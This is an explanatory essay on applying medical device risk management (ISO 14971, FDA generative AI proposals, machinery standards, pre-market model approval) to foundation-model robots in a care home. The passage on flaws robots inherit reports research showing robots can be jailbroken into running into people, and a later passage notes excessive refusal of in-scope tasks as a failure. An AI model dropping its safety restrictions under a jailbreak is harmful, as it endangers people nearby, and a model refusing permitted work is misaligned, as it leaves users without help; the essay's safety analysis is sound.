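# Applying medical device risk management to foundation models that control robots

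## How device regulators manage risk, and what a robot foundation model is

In medical device risk management, the maker of a product such as a pacemaker or an infusion pump states what the product is for, works out how it could hurt someone, reduces those risks, justifies any that remain and monitors the product after sale. This process is awkward to apply to a robot that runs on a foundation model (a large model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks). People can ask such a robot to do almost anything, almost anywhere, and its software changes often. Which parts of the device process, if any, can still work for these robots?

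A hypothetical care home operator has 1,000 robots that run baths and fetch things for residents. Each robot works 8 hours a day and uses a model from a third party. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes a similar care home in 2036, where a resident asks a humanoid for a bath that is "nice and toasty". Much of the difficulty is in judging how hot that should be for a ninety-year-old who no longer feels heat very well. The operator's fleet is also large enough for rare events to matter. It works about 2.9 million hours a year, so an accident that happens once in a million robot-hours would happen there about three times a year.

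### The ISO 14971 process

ISO 14971, now in its third edition (2019), is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. In *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, van Vroonhoven, the convener of the working group behind the standard, divides the process into six steps: a plan, risk assessment, risk control, an evaluation of the overall residual risk, a review before sale, and the collection of information during and after production. The manufacturer returns to the assessment if a control doesn't reduce a risk enough, and may have to do so again if a complaint arrives years after launch. The standard defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and safety as freedom from *unacceptable* risk, so a safe device still carries some risk and someone has to decide how much is acceptable.

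Manufacturers decide what risk is acceptable before they analyze the product. Top management sets a policy for acceptable risk, based on regulations, existing standards, the state of the art and the known concerns of the people affected. In the risk management plan, the manufacturer then turns this policy into acceptance criteria for the particular device. It may use a risk chart, a grid of severity (minor to fatal) against probability (improbable to frequent), with each cell marked negligible, worth reducing further or unacceptable. Probability can be per use, per procedure, per device, per hour or within a population, depending on the kind of device. Van Vroonhoven warns against relying on the grid alone, because regulations and technical standards often determine how far a given risk must be reduced. Setting the criteria in the plan reduces bias in the later judgement, because a team that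 writes them after three years of work on a product will tend to choose criteria that the product meets.

Assessment starts from the intended use, which is what the manufacturer says the product is for, who will use it and under what conditions. European law calls this the "intended purpose". An infusion pump is a good example because its purpose is narrow. *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes pumps that deliver fluids into a patient in a controlled way in a health care facility. The manufacturer's statement would also name the patients, the users, the setting and the operating principle.

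Any use beyond that boundary is misuse. The manufacturer must analyse reasonably foreseeable misuse alongside correct use. This is use that the manufacturer did not intend but can predict from ordinary human behaviour, such as a tired nurse keying in 50 when the prescription says 5.0. Deliberate use for a purpose the manufacturer never specified, which doctors call off-label use, can also count. Sabotage normally does not, although van Vroonhoven accepts that a manufacturer can reasonably foresee an attack by hackers.

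The manufacturer also lists the characteristics of the device that affect safety, such as moving parts, measurement accuracy and the skill users need. A companion report, ISO/TR 24971, has a long set of questions to help identify these characteristics, but warns against using them as a checklist. Another companion, ISO/TS 24971-2, covers machine learning.

The next step is to identify hazards, which the standard distinguishes from hazardous situations and harm. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes someone to the hazard, and harm is the injury or damage that follows. For the pump, suppose the hazard is the drug, morphine, in a bag hanging above the bed. A nurse takes the tubing out of the pump to move the patient and forgets to close the clamp. Gravity then drains the bag into the patient's vein, a fault known as free flow. The patient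 connected to the open line is in a hazardous situation, and the harm is an overdose that stops the patient's breathing. In the care home, the hazard is hot water, the hazardous situation is a resident stepping into the bath, and the harm is a scald.

One hazard can reach a patient by several routes, and one hazardous situation can cause different injuries. Van Vroonhoven asks manufacturers to assess these as separate risks. For pumps, the routes are known well enough to list. RegDesk, a firm that summarises device rules, lists conditions from the FDA's pump guidance that could trigger an alarm, including a blocked line, air in the line, free flow, a flat battery, an exceeded dose limit and a mismatch with the pump's drug library.

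For each hazardous situation the manufacturer estimates how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. The probability of harm, P, splits into two factors:

P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that free flow happens in 1 infusion out of 50,000 and that 1 case in 20 ends in a serious overdose. Then P is 1 in a million infusions. The standard does not require this split, but it is useful because different measures act on different factors. A better clamp lowers P1, while a smaller bag of morphine lowers only P2. Many of the numbers come from experience with earlier or similar devices. Mild harms need estimates too, since a bruise that happens every week may be a higher risk than a death that almost never happens.

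Evaluation compares each estimate with the criteria in the plan. If the risk passes, it becomes a residual risk, the term for what remains once all the controls are in place. If it fails, the manufacturer has to control it, and the standard ranks the ways of doing so:

1. Safer design, which removes the hazardous situation altogether. For the pump, that could be tubing that pinches itself shut whenever someone pulls it out.
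2. A protective measure, such as a guard or a free-flow alarm.
3. Information for users: a warning, an instruction to close the clamp first, or training.

The manufacturer must then verify that the measure is in place and works, and check that it has not introduced new risks. An alarm can introduce a new risk, for example, because staff learn to ignore one that goes off too often. RegDesk reports that the FDA wants pump makers to address both false and missed alarms in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

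If a risk remains unacceptable and no further control is practicable, the manufacturer may weigh it against the benefit of using the device. If the benefit does not outweigh the risk, the manufacturer can only change the device, restrict its intended use (by excluding vulnerable patients, for instance) or abandon development. Benefit here means benefit to health, including quality of life. This definition fits a pump better than a robot that fetches newspapers, though a robot that helps someone bathe surely provides some health benefit.

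Many small risks can add up to a large one, even if each is acceptable alone. The manufacturer therefore weighs the overall residual risk, which combines all the remaining risks, against the benefits of the intended use. Earlier editions of the standard did this in two stages and left it unclear when benefits could be considered. The 2019 edition has a single evaluation, with its method and criteria written into the plan beforehand. The manufacturer must also tell users about any significant risk that remains, so that a doctor can, for example, choose a different device for a frail patient. This disclosure does not count as a risk control, unlike a warning that tells the user what to do.

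Before the first sale, the manufacturer reviews whether it has carried out the risk management plan and signs a report. The supporting file must let a reader trace every hazard through its analysis and controls to the remaining risk. Once the product is sold, the manufacturer collects and uses experience with it, which is called post-market surveillance. Van Vroonhoven stresses that the manufacturer must actively seek this information rather than wait for complaints. The search covers users, suppliers, new standards and similar products, including some that are not medical. The manufacturer must act if it finds a previously unidentified hazard, a risk that has grown past the acceptable level, a benefit that no longer outweighs the risk, or a change in the state of the art. Acting can mean reopening the file, adding controls or dealing with devices already in use.

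Applying this sequence to robots is plausible because little in it is specific to pumps. Hovestadt's *Risk Management in Medical Devices and Artificial Intelligence* describes a generic process that both manufacturers and suppliers can use, and that also extends to certain products with no medical purpose that European device law covers. The standard's definition of harm includes damage to property and the environment.

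### Who enforces it

A standard becomes binding when a regulator requires it. In the United States, the FDA's quality rule for device manufacturers has incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for device quality systems, since 2 February 2026. The rule "now specifically requires risk management", according to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026), and *FDA QMSR*, a guide by the consultancy NAMSA, advises companies to expect inspectors to begin with the risk management file. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Sarata (2023), in *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices*, gives the elastic bandage as an example of Class I, the stethoscope of Class II and the silicone breast implant of Class III. General controls, such as registration and incident reporting, apply to all three classes. Class II adds special controls, and Class III requires premarket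 approval, the most demanding route. Most Class II devices reach the market through a 510(k) notification, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A device with no such predecessor starts in Class III even if its risks are low, unless the manufacturer obtains a lower class through a "de novo" request, as the FDA's *Overview of Medical Device Classification and Reclassification* explains. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 devices that contain AI, most of them through the 510(k) route and apparently none of them generative, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The same briefing notes that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged.

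The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to run a quality system that addresses risk management, and van Vroonhoven finds no difference in content between its risk requirements and those of the 2019 standard. For any device above the lowest risk class, the manufacturer must have a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, examine its quality system and technical documents before the product may carry the CE mark. No central agency approves the product, but national authorities enforce the rules once it is on the market. In both the American and the European systems, whether a product counts as a medical device depends mainly on whether it has a medical purpose. American law, as Sarata explains, covers products meant for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, so a robot that runs baths and carries towels most likely falls outside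 it. The process would therefore apply to such a robot only if the care home operator adopted it voluntarily or a legislature extended it.

### How a foundation model moves a robot

Most robots in use today do a single task. Rachman and colleagues put the number of single-purpose industrial robots at around 5 million, with jobs such as spray-painting cars or assembling circuit boards. Their controllers follow a fixed path or respond to simple triggers, sometimes with adjustments based on sensor readings. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026), a survey from Siemens and the University of Wuppertal, describes classical control as deterministic but inflexible, because engineers tailor it to a particular robot, setting and task.

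A bath-filler designed this way would have a button, a mixing valve, a thermometer and a float. The user would press the button and could not ask for a "toasty" bath. The machine would mix the water to 38 degrees Celsius and stop at a set level. An engineer could list every state the machine can be in and ask what would happen in each one if the thermometer broke.

A vision-language-action model works differently. It turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements, and it does so in a cycle:

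1. The model converts the images and the words into a common format, often tokens, the small units in which language models handle text.
2. It processes them together and produces an action, which may be a set of motor commands, joint velocities or forces.
3. The robot moves, the scene changes, the cameras send new images and the cycle starts again.

Kube and colleagues see this loop as a fundamental difference between robotics and tasks that involve only language or images. Each action changes what the robot senses next, so after a slightly bad grasp, the model has to continue from a slightly worse position. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) includes the same loop in its definition of the field, which covers systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world "through continuous feedback under real-world constraints".

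Many designs pair a slower planning model with a faster control model. The planner reasons about the request and breaks it into sub-goals. If a resident needs a bath, the sub-goals might be to go to the bathroom, put in the plug, open the taps, check the temperature and go back for the resident. The control model takes each sub-goal in turn and generates the movements to carry it out. Kube and colleagues also describe integrated models that do both jobs. Newer designs add a world model, which predicts how the scene will develop. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) credits world models with making robots steadier when their surroundings change.

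The division matters for risk because the planner and the control model can fail separately. The planner can leave out the temperature check, so that the control model correctly carries out a plan that fills the bath with scalding water. Or the plan can be sound, but the robot knocks the hot tap with its elbow while reaching for the towel rail. Both failures come from behaviour learned from large and varied data, not from a faulty rule that an engineer wrote. Kube and colleagues note that models trained in this way show abilities well beyond what their designers set out to build. A robot maker can still add a conventional limit, such as a valve that blocks water above a certain temperature, but that valve does not prevent scalds from a kettle.

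This breadth is also the commercial point of a generalist robot, meaning one that runs on a foundation model and is meant for many tasks, including some its maker did not list. A new task for a fixed-function machine needs new engineering, which is a natural time to look for new hazards. The ambition is that a generalist robot may need only a new sentence from a resident. Kube and colleagues rank control methods by level, the highest being a machine that takes on new tasks from a high-level instruction or a demonstration, much as a human worker does. They place current models one level below, where some tuning for each use is still normal.

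The finished robot, as delivered to the user, would have to go through the ISO 14971 process as a whole, including its body, sensors, model, software and safety hardware. In the care home, several companies may have made those parts. The FDA's quality rule, for comparison, applies to manufacturers of finished devices.

### What generalist robots are doing in late 2026

Shipment figures exist mainly for humanoids, an imperfect stand-in for robots that run on foundation models. Not every humanoid runs on one, and Rachman and colleagues expect much of the AI that enters the physical world in the near term to take less human shapes. Counterpoint, a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. It counted more than 16,000 more in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台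 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), for a total above 38,000 in nine months.

Other counts are far higher. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report a Chinese industry body's figure of more than 40,000 shipments from China alone in the first six months. For the full year, Counterpoint projected in August that shipments would exceed 50,000, while Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of around 82,000. Gaps this large suggest that the counters define "humanoid" or "shipment" differently. They do agree that shipments are rising. Rachman and colleagues put the 2024 figure at roughly 2,500.

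Few of these machines do anything like care work. In Counterpoint's breakdown of shipments for the first half of the year, more than 60% went to entertainment, performance, research and the production of training data, about 19% to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing, and 5% to warehousing and logistics. In April, IDC (2026), another research firm, put more than 85% of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. The mix is shifting, and DIGITIMES attributes the third quarter's growth mainly to shops, theme parks and public places. AGIBOT, the largest vendor, has groups of its G2 robots doing real production work on lines that make consumer electronics and car parts, and Galbot's robots work in automated pharmacies. UBTECH has launched a brand for the home, aimed at companionship, education and entertainment. Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind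 quoted by Rachman and colleagues, expects robots in daily life within 5 to 10 years.

Poor reliability holds these models back. Kube and colleagues used a language model to score 324 models against 149 criteria for industrial use, and validated its judgements against those of experts. Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria. The survey dates from March 2026, and models have improved since. In November, Rachman and colleagues wrote that general-purpose frontier models now show an astonishing ability to run robots, but they also called the more versatile robots glitchy.

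They point out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day if it makes 10,000 movements a day. In the care home, 1,000 robots would make 100,000 mistakes a day. Nearly all would be minor, such as fumbling a towel. Estimating risk under ISO 14971 therefore also requires knowing how many of those mistakes expose a resident to something dangerous (P1) and how many of the exposures end in injury (P2). The success rate also leaves out accidents in which the robot makes every movement as intended, such as when it hears "toasty", runs the bath at 50 degrees and helps the resident in.

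## The case for assessing the finished robot in a limited use

If a resident asks for a "toasty" bath and the robot requests 50-degree water, the risk of scalding depends partly on the plumbing. A mixing valve that blocks water above 41 degrees would keep the bath at 41, but without the valve the same request can scald the resident. Testing the model alone could not distinguish the two cases, because its output is the same in both.

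The view that the device process carries over to generalist robots starts from the premise that harm comes from a finished robot working among particular people. ISO 14971 already deals with finished products in a stated use. On this view, the model is a component from a supplier, like a motor or a battery. The robot's manufacturer only has to work out what the robot can do in a particular building with particular residents, even if nobody can list everything the model could do. Limiting the use also limits the later steps, because the manufacturer has a fixed set of rooms to search for hazards, knows how frail the residents are, and has a list of tasks to test. The argument assumes that the manufacturer can write the limits down and that the robot will stay within them when a resident asks for something else.

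### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (18 August 2026) is the fullest official statement of this approach. It is about medical devices that use generative AI (models that produce new text, images or other content), not robots.

The FDA states that its discussion paper does not propose policy changes or set expectations for the evidence in future applications. The agency also leaves open whether it already has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Covington, reports that many in the industry had expected draft guidance instead. Formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in general in 2019 and an action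 plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later. Manufacturers therefore have nothing to comply with yet, but the paper shows how the FDA is thinking.

The FDA's difficulty in assessing generative devices is much like the difficulty of assessing generalist robots. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the features that concern the agency: these devices accept open-ended inputs, perform several subtasks, vary in their outputs and change over time. Traditional software testing runs a representative sample of inputs and checks the outputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA as writing that, for a generative device, the range "may be too large for such testing to be practical".

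The agency still treats the product as the thing to assess. In the approach Eglovitch describes, a manufacturer would evaluate the finished device, set up as people will use it, instead of testing the foundation model by itself. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy that sells regulatory services, quotes the underlying principle that the FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". In the care home, the manufacturer would assess the whole robot, including its cameras, arms, temperature sensor, standing instructions and model, set up as the residents will meet it. If the gripper changed, the manufacturer would need to assess the robot again, even if the model stayed the same.

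Assessing the finished robot puts the work on the company that knows how it will be used. The model's developer may not know that a customer is using its model to control a robot that bathes people, but the robot's manufacturer does. The manufacturer may, however, know little about the model. Eglovitch reports that the FDA counts limited visibility into third-party models among the risks. The agency suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with it. Such a filing would not authorise the model for any use, and the device's manufacturer would still have to show that the device is safe and effective, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

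Groups representing health care providers are also lobbying the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). A care home operator would probably take the same view of a robot's maker.

### Placing the care home robot on the two axes

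The paper proposes grading each function of a device on two axes. The activity axis describes how far the function directs or takes action, and how independently. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists the four positions on this axis, and the table adds equivalents from the care home.

| Position on the activity axis | Medical example | Care home equivalent |
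|---|---|---|
| Informational/Non-Directive | A risk score for a future cardiovascular event | Telling a resident when the bathroom is free |
| Informational/Action-Directing | A strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care | Telling a resident that the bath is ready to get into |
| Action-Taking/HCP-Supervised (HCP means health care professional) | Starting a set of clinical orders under a clinician's supervision | Filling the bath while a nurse checks the water |
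| Action-Taking/Fully Autonomous | Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat | Filling the bath and helping the resident in, with nobody else there |

The other axis is the consequence of relying on an incorrect output, which ranges from limited to severe. A function that only provides information can still rank high. Innolitics reports that the FDA gives a low ranking to advice on using hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy, and a high ranking to advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain. Similarly, prescribing antibiotics for strep carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with similar supervision.

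The care home robot's place on the grid therefore depends on the task. It is fully autonomous both when it fetches a towel by itself and when it runs a bath by itself, but the worst likely result of fetching a towel is bringing the wrong one, while the worst result of running a bath is a fatal scald. The bath therefore belongs in the corner where both axes are highest. An operator could move it down the activity axis by having a nurse check the water each time, but the robot would then save much less labour than intended.

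Several of the FDA's refinements would rate the bath as even higher risk. The agency is considering whether functions that patients use directly are riskier, because patients may not recognise an incorrect output. A ninety-year-old with little feeling for heat is an extreme case. The FDA may also give a higher rating to measurement functions, such as the robot's reading of the water temperature, because users often cannot check them. A conversation can become more directive as it goes on, so the FDA wants to assess realistic exchanges from start to finish. In the care home, that could mean a resident who asks for "a bit warmer" four times. In the FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an output less directive, so a disclaimer would do little to lower the rating.

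Lenz (2026) argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the two axes mirror the probability and severity of ISO 14971. As a device becomes more autonomous, people oversee it less, and an incorrect output is more likely to cause harm. This is right, but the activity axis captures only part of the probability. Supervision mostly affects whether someone catches an error before it hurts anyone, not how often the robot makes one. A supervised robot that overheats one bath in ten could easily be more dangerous than an unsupervised one that overheats one in a million. The grid can help a regulator decide how much evidence to ask for, but the manufacturer still has to estimate P1 and P2.

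The second axis also has a gap when applied to robots. "Relying on an incorrect output" makes sense for a diagnosis or a dose, because a person acts on it. But if a robot reaching for the towel rail knocks over a resident, the resident has not relied on any output. The manufacturer needs machinery safety methods for collisions, crushed fingers and falls.

### How the axes were received

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device manufacturers and foundation model providers, supports the two axes in principle. It wants the FDA to use them for risk management and to decide what evidence to require, not as a new classification system that would automatically trigger a particular route to market.

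The Chamber's main complaint is that the paper gives no consistent basis for placing a device on either axis. Two manufacturers could describe similar devices differently, and FDA reviewers would have no common standard for deciding which description was right. The Chamber asks for objective criteria and worked examples. It also warns against sharp lines between categories, because companies may then design devices to qualify for a category instead of to reduce risk. For example, if "supervised" brought a much lighter burden than "autonomous", the manufacturer of the care home robot might add a button for a nurse to press before each bath, and a busy nurse would press it without looking.

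The Chamber also objects to treating every patient-facing function as riskier. It would assess risk by how an output leads to clinical action, including whether a qualified person reviews the output first. The bath would still rank as high risk, because in the autonomous version nobody checks the water before it reaches the resident.

The Chamber's position on testing is close to the pure limited-use view. It asks the FDA to evaluate performance on specific tasks under defined conditions of use, and to drop broad claims of "competency", a term the agency borrows from the way doctors qualify.

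Covington notes that the paper also does not explain what scrutiny each region of the grid would receive, or how the grid relates to Classes I to III. Lenz makes what may be the most serious criticism for robots, that the FDA does not discuss how to write design inputs for a device whose outputs vary. Design inputs are the written requirements that a product has to meet, and acceptance criteria should come from them. Before anyone can test whether the robot handles "toasty" correctly, someone has to decide which temperatures are correct for which users.

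### Clearances with narrow outputs

The FDA has already cleared devices built on foundation models. For these devices, the manufacturer puts a broad model inside a product with a short, fixed list of possible outputs, then tests the product on that list.

The clearest examples come from Aidoc, a company that makes AI for medical imaging. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026) searched the FDA's public summaries up to 1 May 2026 and found only two that use the phrase "foundation model", both for Aidoc products cleared in January and February. The software analyses CT scans and highlights cases with suspected findings. One product covers four groups of findings: a collapsed lung, fluid around the heart, a large aortic aneurysm, and a broken or dislocated shoulder. The underlying model may well detect other things, but the product does not report them. A tester can run the product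 on scans with known answers and count the misses and false alarms, much as with older software. Innolitics stresses that the evidence must support the specific medical uses in the application, however powerful the model is.

The consultancy's full count of 14 devices is generous, because it infers eight of them from press releases, research papers and similar clues. One of the eight, Paige Prostate, is older than its maker's foundation model. But the two explicit cases are probably an undercount. Aidoc announced that a rib fracture tool cleared in December 2024 ran on its foundation model, while the FDA summary describes only a "deep learning algorithm". Innolitics suspects that companies use familiar words to make it easier to show equivalence with an older device.

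Sources disagree on whether the FDA has authorised any generative device. After the August paper, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component and that none was generative. Innolitics, however, points to a product with a large language model in it that the FDA cleared on 23 December 2025. The product comes from UpDoc, a company that uses AI to follow up with patients between visits. Both may be right, because the FDA's definition, as given in Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), covers only devices in which generative AI is integral to the output or functionality. Innolitics describes the UpDoc product as a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol. If that protocol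 makes the medical decisions, the agency may not count the product as generative.

More open-ended products are still awaiting authorisation. On 27 November 2026, Harrison.ai announced that its software for drafting radiology reports had received a breakthrough designation, which brings closer contact with the FDA during development. According to the company's release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the software is still for investigational use only, and a radiologist would review and approve every report. The release adds that only 16% of breakthrough devices have received marketing authorisation. Some generative products can reach patients through a pilot programme called TEMPO, which exempts them from premarket authorisation while their makers collect real-world data. MedTech Dive reports that one participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy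 by phone with an AI voice agent.

Part of the constrained design would transfer to the care home. The model could interpret what the resident wants, and ordinary software could then choose among three permitted temperatures. But the robot also has to move its arms around a wet, frail person, and a list of three options can't cover those movements. And the robot acts on the resident directly, whereas Aidoc's software passes its findings to a human reader. The clearances are good evidence that a narrow output makes a broad model testable, but much weaker evidence about machines that act.

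### The same process in machinery safety

Machinery safety is the nearest model for the physical side, and it uses much the same loop as ISO 14971. ISO 12100, the general standard for machine risk assessment, dates from 2010. It requires the designer to set the limits of the machine, including its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and then to assess and reduce the risks, with the same order of preference for controls as ISO 14971. The loop works even for a factory press, which has no medical benefit to weigh against its risks.

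Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers to carry out this kind of risk assessment. It also has new rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy. The manufacturer must consider hazards that could arise later, as the machine's behaviour evolves in the way its designers intended. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, so the limited use is built into the machine as well as stated in the manual. People must also be able to correct the machine at all times.

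The Regulation also requires an outside body to assess machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour when they perform a safety function, such as stopping an arm before it hits someone. This requirement would not apply if a manufacturer let a foundation model choose the robot's movements but left the stopping to a conventional controller. For most other machinery, manufacturers can assess conformity themselves. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is also unclear whether the term covers a model that no longer learns after sale.

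Industrial robot standards already apply the finished-product principle, which robot engineers arrived at independently of generative AI. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, has one part for the robot and another for the application, meaning the robot together with its tool, workpiece and surroundings. An arm that is harmless with a foam gripper can be lethal with a knife. For the same reason, the new edition uses "collaborative" to describe applications in which people share a space with a robot, not the robot itself.

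The standard covers industrial settings, however, not care homes. ISO 13482, first published in 2014, is closer because it covers personal care robots, including mobile servants that fetch things. The usual safe response to a fault is to cut the power, but a two-legged humanoid that balances actively will then fall over, possibly onto a resident. ISO 25785-1, which is meant to set safety requirements for such robots in industry, is still unfinished.

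China, where manufacturers shipped tens of thousands of humanoids in the first half of 2026, is writing standards for them as a group. In February 2026, a committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology released a framework for humanoid robots and embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body), in which safety and ethics form one of six parts. A framework like this mainly sets out which standards to write, so a manufacturer could not use it alone to assess a robot that runs baths.

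### Does a limited use defeat the purpose?

The main objection to assessing the finished robot in a limited use is commercial. People buy a generalist robot because they can give it a new task by describing it in a sentence. If every task needs its own risk assessment, the care home loses that flexibility and has paid more for a humanoid that does the same job as the push-button bath-filler.

Defenders of the limited use can reply that a robot limited to certain tasks keeps most of its generality. The same robot can cope with forty different bathrooms, unfamiliar taps, a towel on the floor and a resident who mumbles, none of which a fixed machine can handle. A stated use can also cover several tasks. Aidoc's tools went from one finding to as many as 11 in a single workflow, and a robot could begin with towels and newspapers and add baths once the evidence is good enough. Low-risk tasks would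 need little evidence under the FDA's grid, so most of the effort would go to the few tasks that can kill someone.

This reply is persuasive for a care home operator, who buys 1,000 robots for work that can be listed in advance, but less so for a household that wants help with whatever comes up. Adding tasks also gets harder as the list grows, because tasks interact. A robot with 40 approved tasks has 780 pairs of tasks, and some pairs, such as carrying a hot drink while steadying a resident, are dangerous even if each task is safe alone.

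The robot must also refuse tasks that are not on the list, without refusing too much. The FDA's proposed tests include one for whether a device stays within its scope under pressure. A robot that accepts every request does not have a limited use, even if limits are written in its manual. Innolitics notes that excessive refusal counts as a failure too. For example, a robot would not be much use if it refused to pass a resident her glasses because nobody had assessed it with glasses.

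## The case for approving the model before it is sold

Whether a robot refuses the right requests depends largely on its model, which the robot's manufacturer may have bought from another company. In the care home, one model runs all 1,000 robots, and other manufacturers may sell quite different robots that use it too. If the model takes "toasty" to mean 50 degrees, all of those robots have the same problem. Some researchers therefore want a regulator to examine the foundation model itself before anyone builds a product on it, and to have the power to keep it off the market.

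### One flaw in every robot

A shared flaw can make accidents cluster. If worn valves cause three accidents a year across the fleet, the accidents will be spread fairly evenly, because valves fail one at a time. A flaw in the model could have the same average but cause no accidents for ten years, then 30 on the first very cold evening when everyone wants a hotter bath. Staff could learn from the valve accidents as they happened, but they would have no warning of the model's. If a few models dominate, a subtle flaw in one of them can turn up everywhere, a kind of risk that *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls monoculture.

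Robots inherit flaws from their models. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes research showing that commercially available four-legged robots and driving assistants are open to jailbreaking (wording a request so that a model drops its safety restrictions), just like the language models they run on. An attacker could use this to make a robot run into people. Ordinary errors carry over too. A chatbot that misidentifies an object in a photo gives a wrong answer, but a robot may carry out a sensible-looking plan with the wrong object, such as pouring bleach into the bath after mistaking it for bath oil.

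The robot's manufacturer is badly placed to find these flaws. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out that companies that deploy a model tend to have less expertise and money than its developer, and lack access to proprietary information about it. A manufacturer can send the model requests and watch what it does, but usually can't inspect the training data or the developer's internal test results. Ten manufacturers using the same model would each repeat many of the same tests without that information, whereas a regulator with legal powers could inspect it once for all of them.

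### What the Ada Lovelace Institute would borrow from the FDA

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) develops this idea in detail. The institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, reviewed the literature and interviewed 20 experts from industry, academia, think tanks and government. It focused on how the FDA regulates Class III devices, the highest-risk class, and identified five features of the FDA's approach that reduce risk. The table pairs each feature with what the institute proposes for foundation models.

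| Feature of FDA oversight | Proposed equivalent for foundation models |
|---|---|
| More scrutiny for riskier and newer products | Evaluations and audits at every stage from training to use |
| Contact with the developer from early on | Advance notice to the regulator of large training runs |
| Legal power to see data and records and to inspect | Documentation of training data, and access to the model for regulators and independent evaluators |
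| Burden of proof on the developer | An approval gate just before the model becomes widely available |
| A balance between safety and access | Faster routes for clearly beneficial products, and help for small companies |

The institute argues that an approval gate works best after a risk has arisen and can be identified, but before it spreads beyond anyone's control. For a foundation model, that is just before other businesses can build on the model. The developer would submit its internal test results, outside audits and the findings of red teams, who try to make the model misbehave. It might also run a small, supervised trial in real conditions. There are no agreed standards for what counts as a pass, so the institute would have the regulator start with lighter approval requirements and heavy disclosure, then set firm thresholds as it learns.

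Some risks cannot be identified until the intended use is clear (the institute's example is whether a product will go into a hospital or a care home), so in high-risk sectors the institute would add a second approval gate for the finished application. It takes this arrangement from the FDA's treatment of off-the-shelf software, which needs further approval for a critical use unless the agency has already approved it for that use. For the care home robot, the model's developer would go through the first gate and the robot's manufacturer through the second. The second review should be easier because a regulator would already have examined the model.

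The FDA also has a category called software of unknown provenance, for software whose development history or safety properties are unknown. A device maker must either isolate such software from the critical parts of the device or test it to show it is safe. A robot manufacturer could isolate an unreviewed model from the hot water by fitting a mixing valve, but could not isolate it from the robot's arms, because the model has to control them.

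The institute concludes that foundation models are at least as complex as Class III devices, more novel and potentially as dangerous. The main difference is that nobody yet understands well how foundation models could cause harm. The FDA can review general drug-dispensing software, which has familiar risks, so a wide range of uses does not in itself prevent approval. But a foundation model could gain a dangerous ability from its training data, later tuning or the product someone builds around it.

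The FDA process works much better for a device with a narrow purpose, as an imaginary example in the institute's paper shows. Software guides a robotic arm to a vein to take blood, and its developer runs trials at 15 sites with 50 patients each, aiming for 98% accuracy. Everyone agrees on what counts as a success, so testing 750 patients gives a meaningful measure of accuracy. Nobody could write an equivalent target for the model in the care home, because its next request might be for a different kind of task, such as folding a wheelchair.

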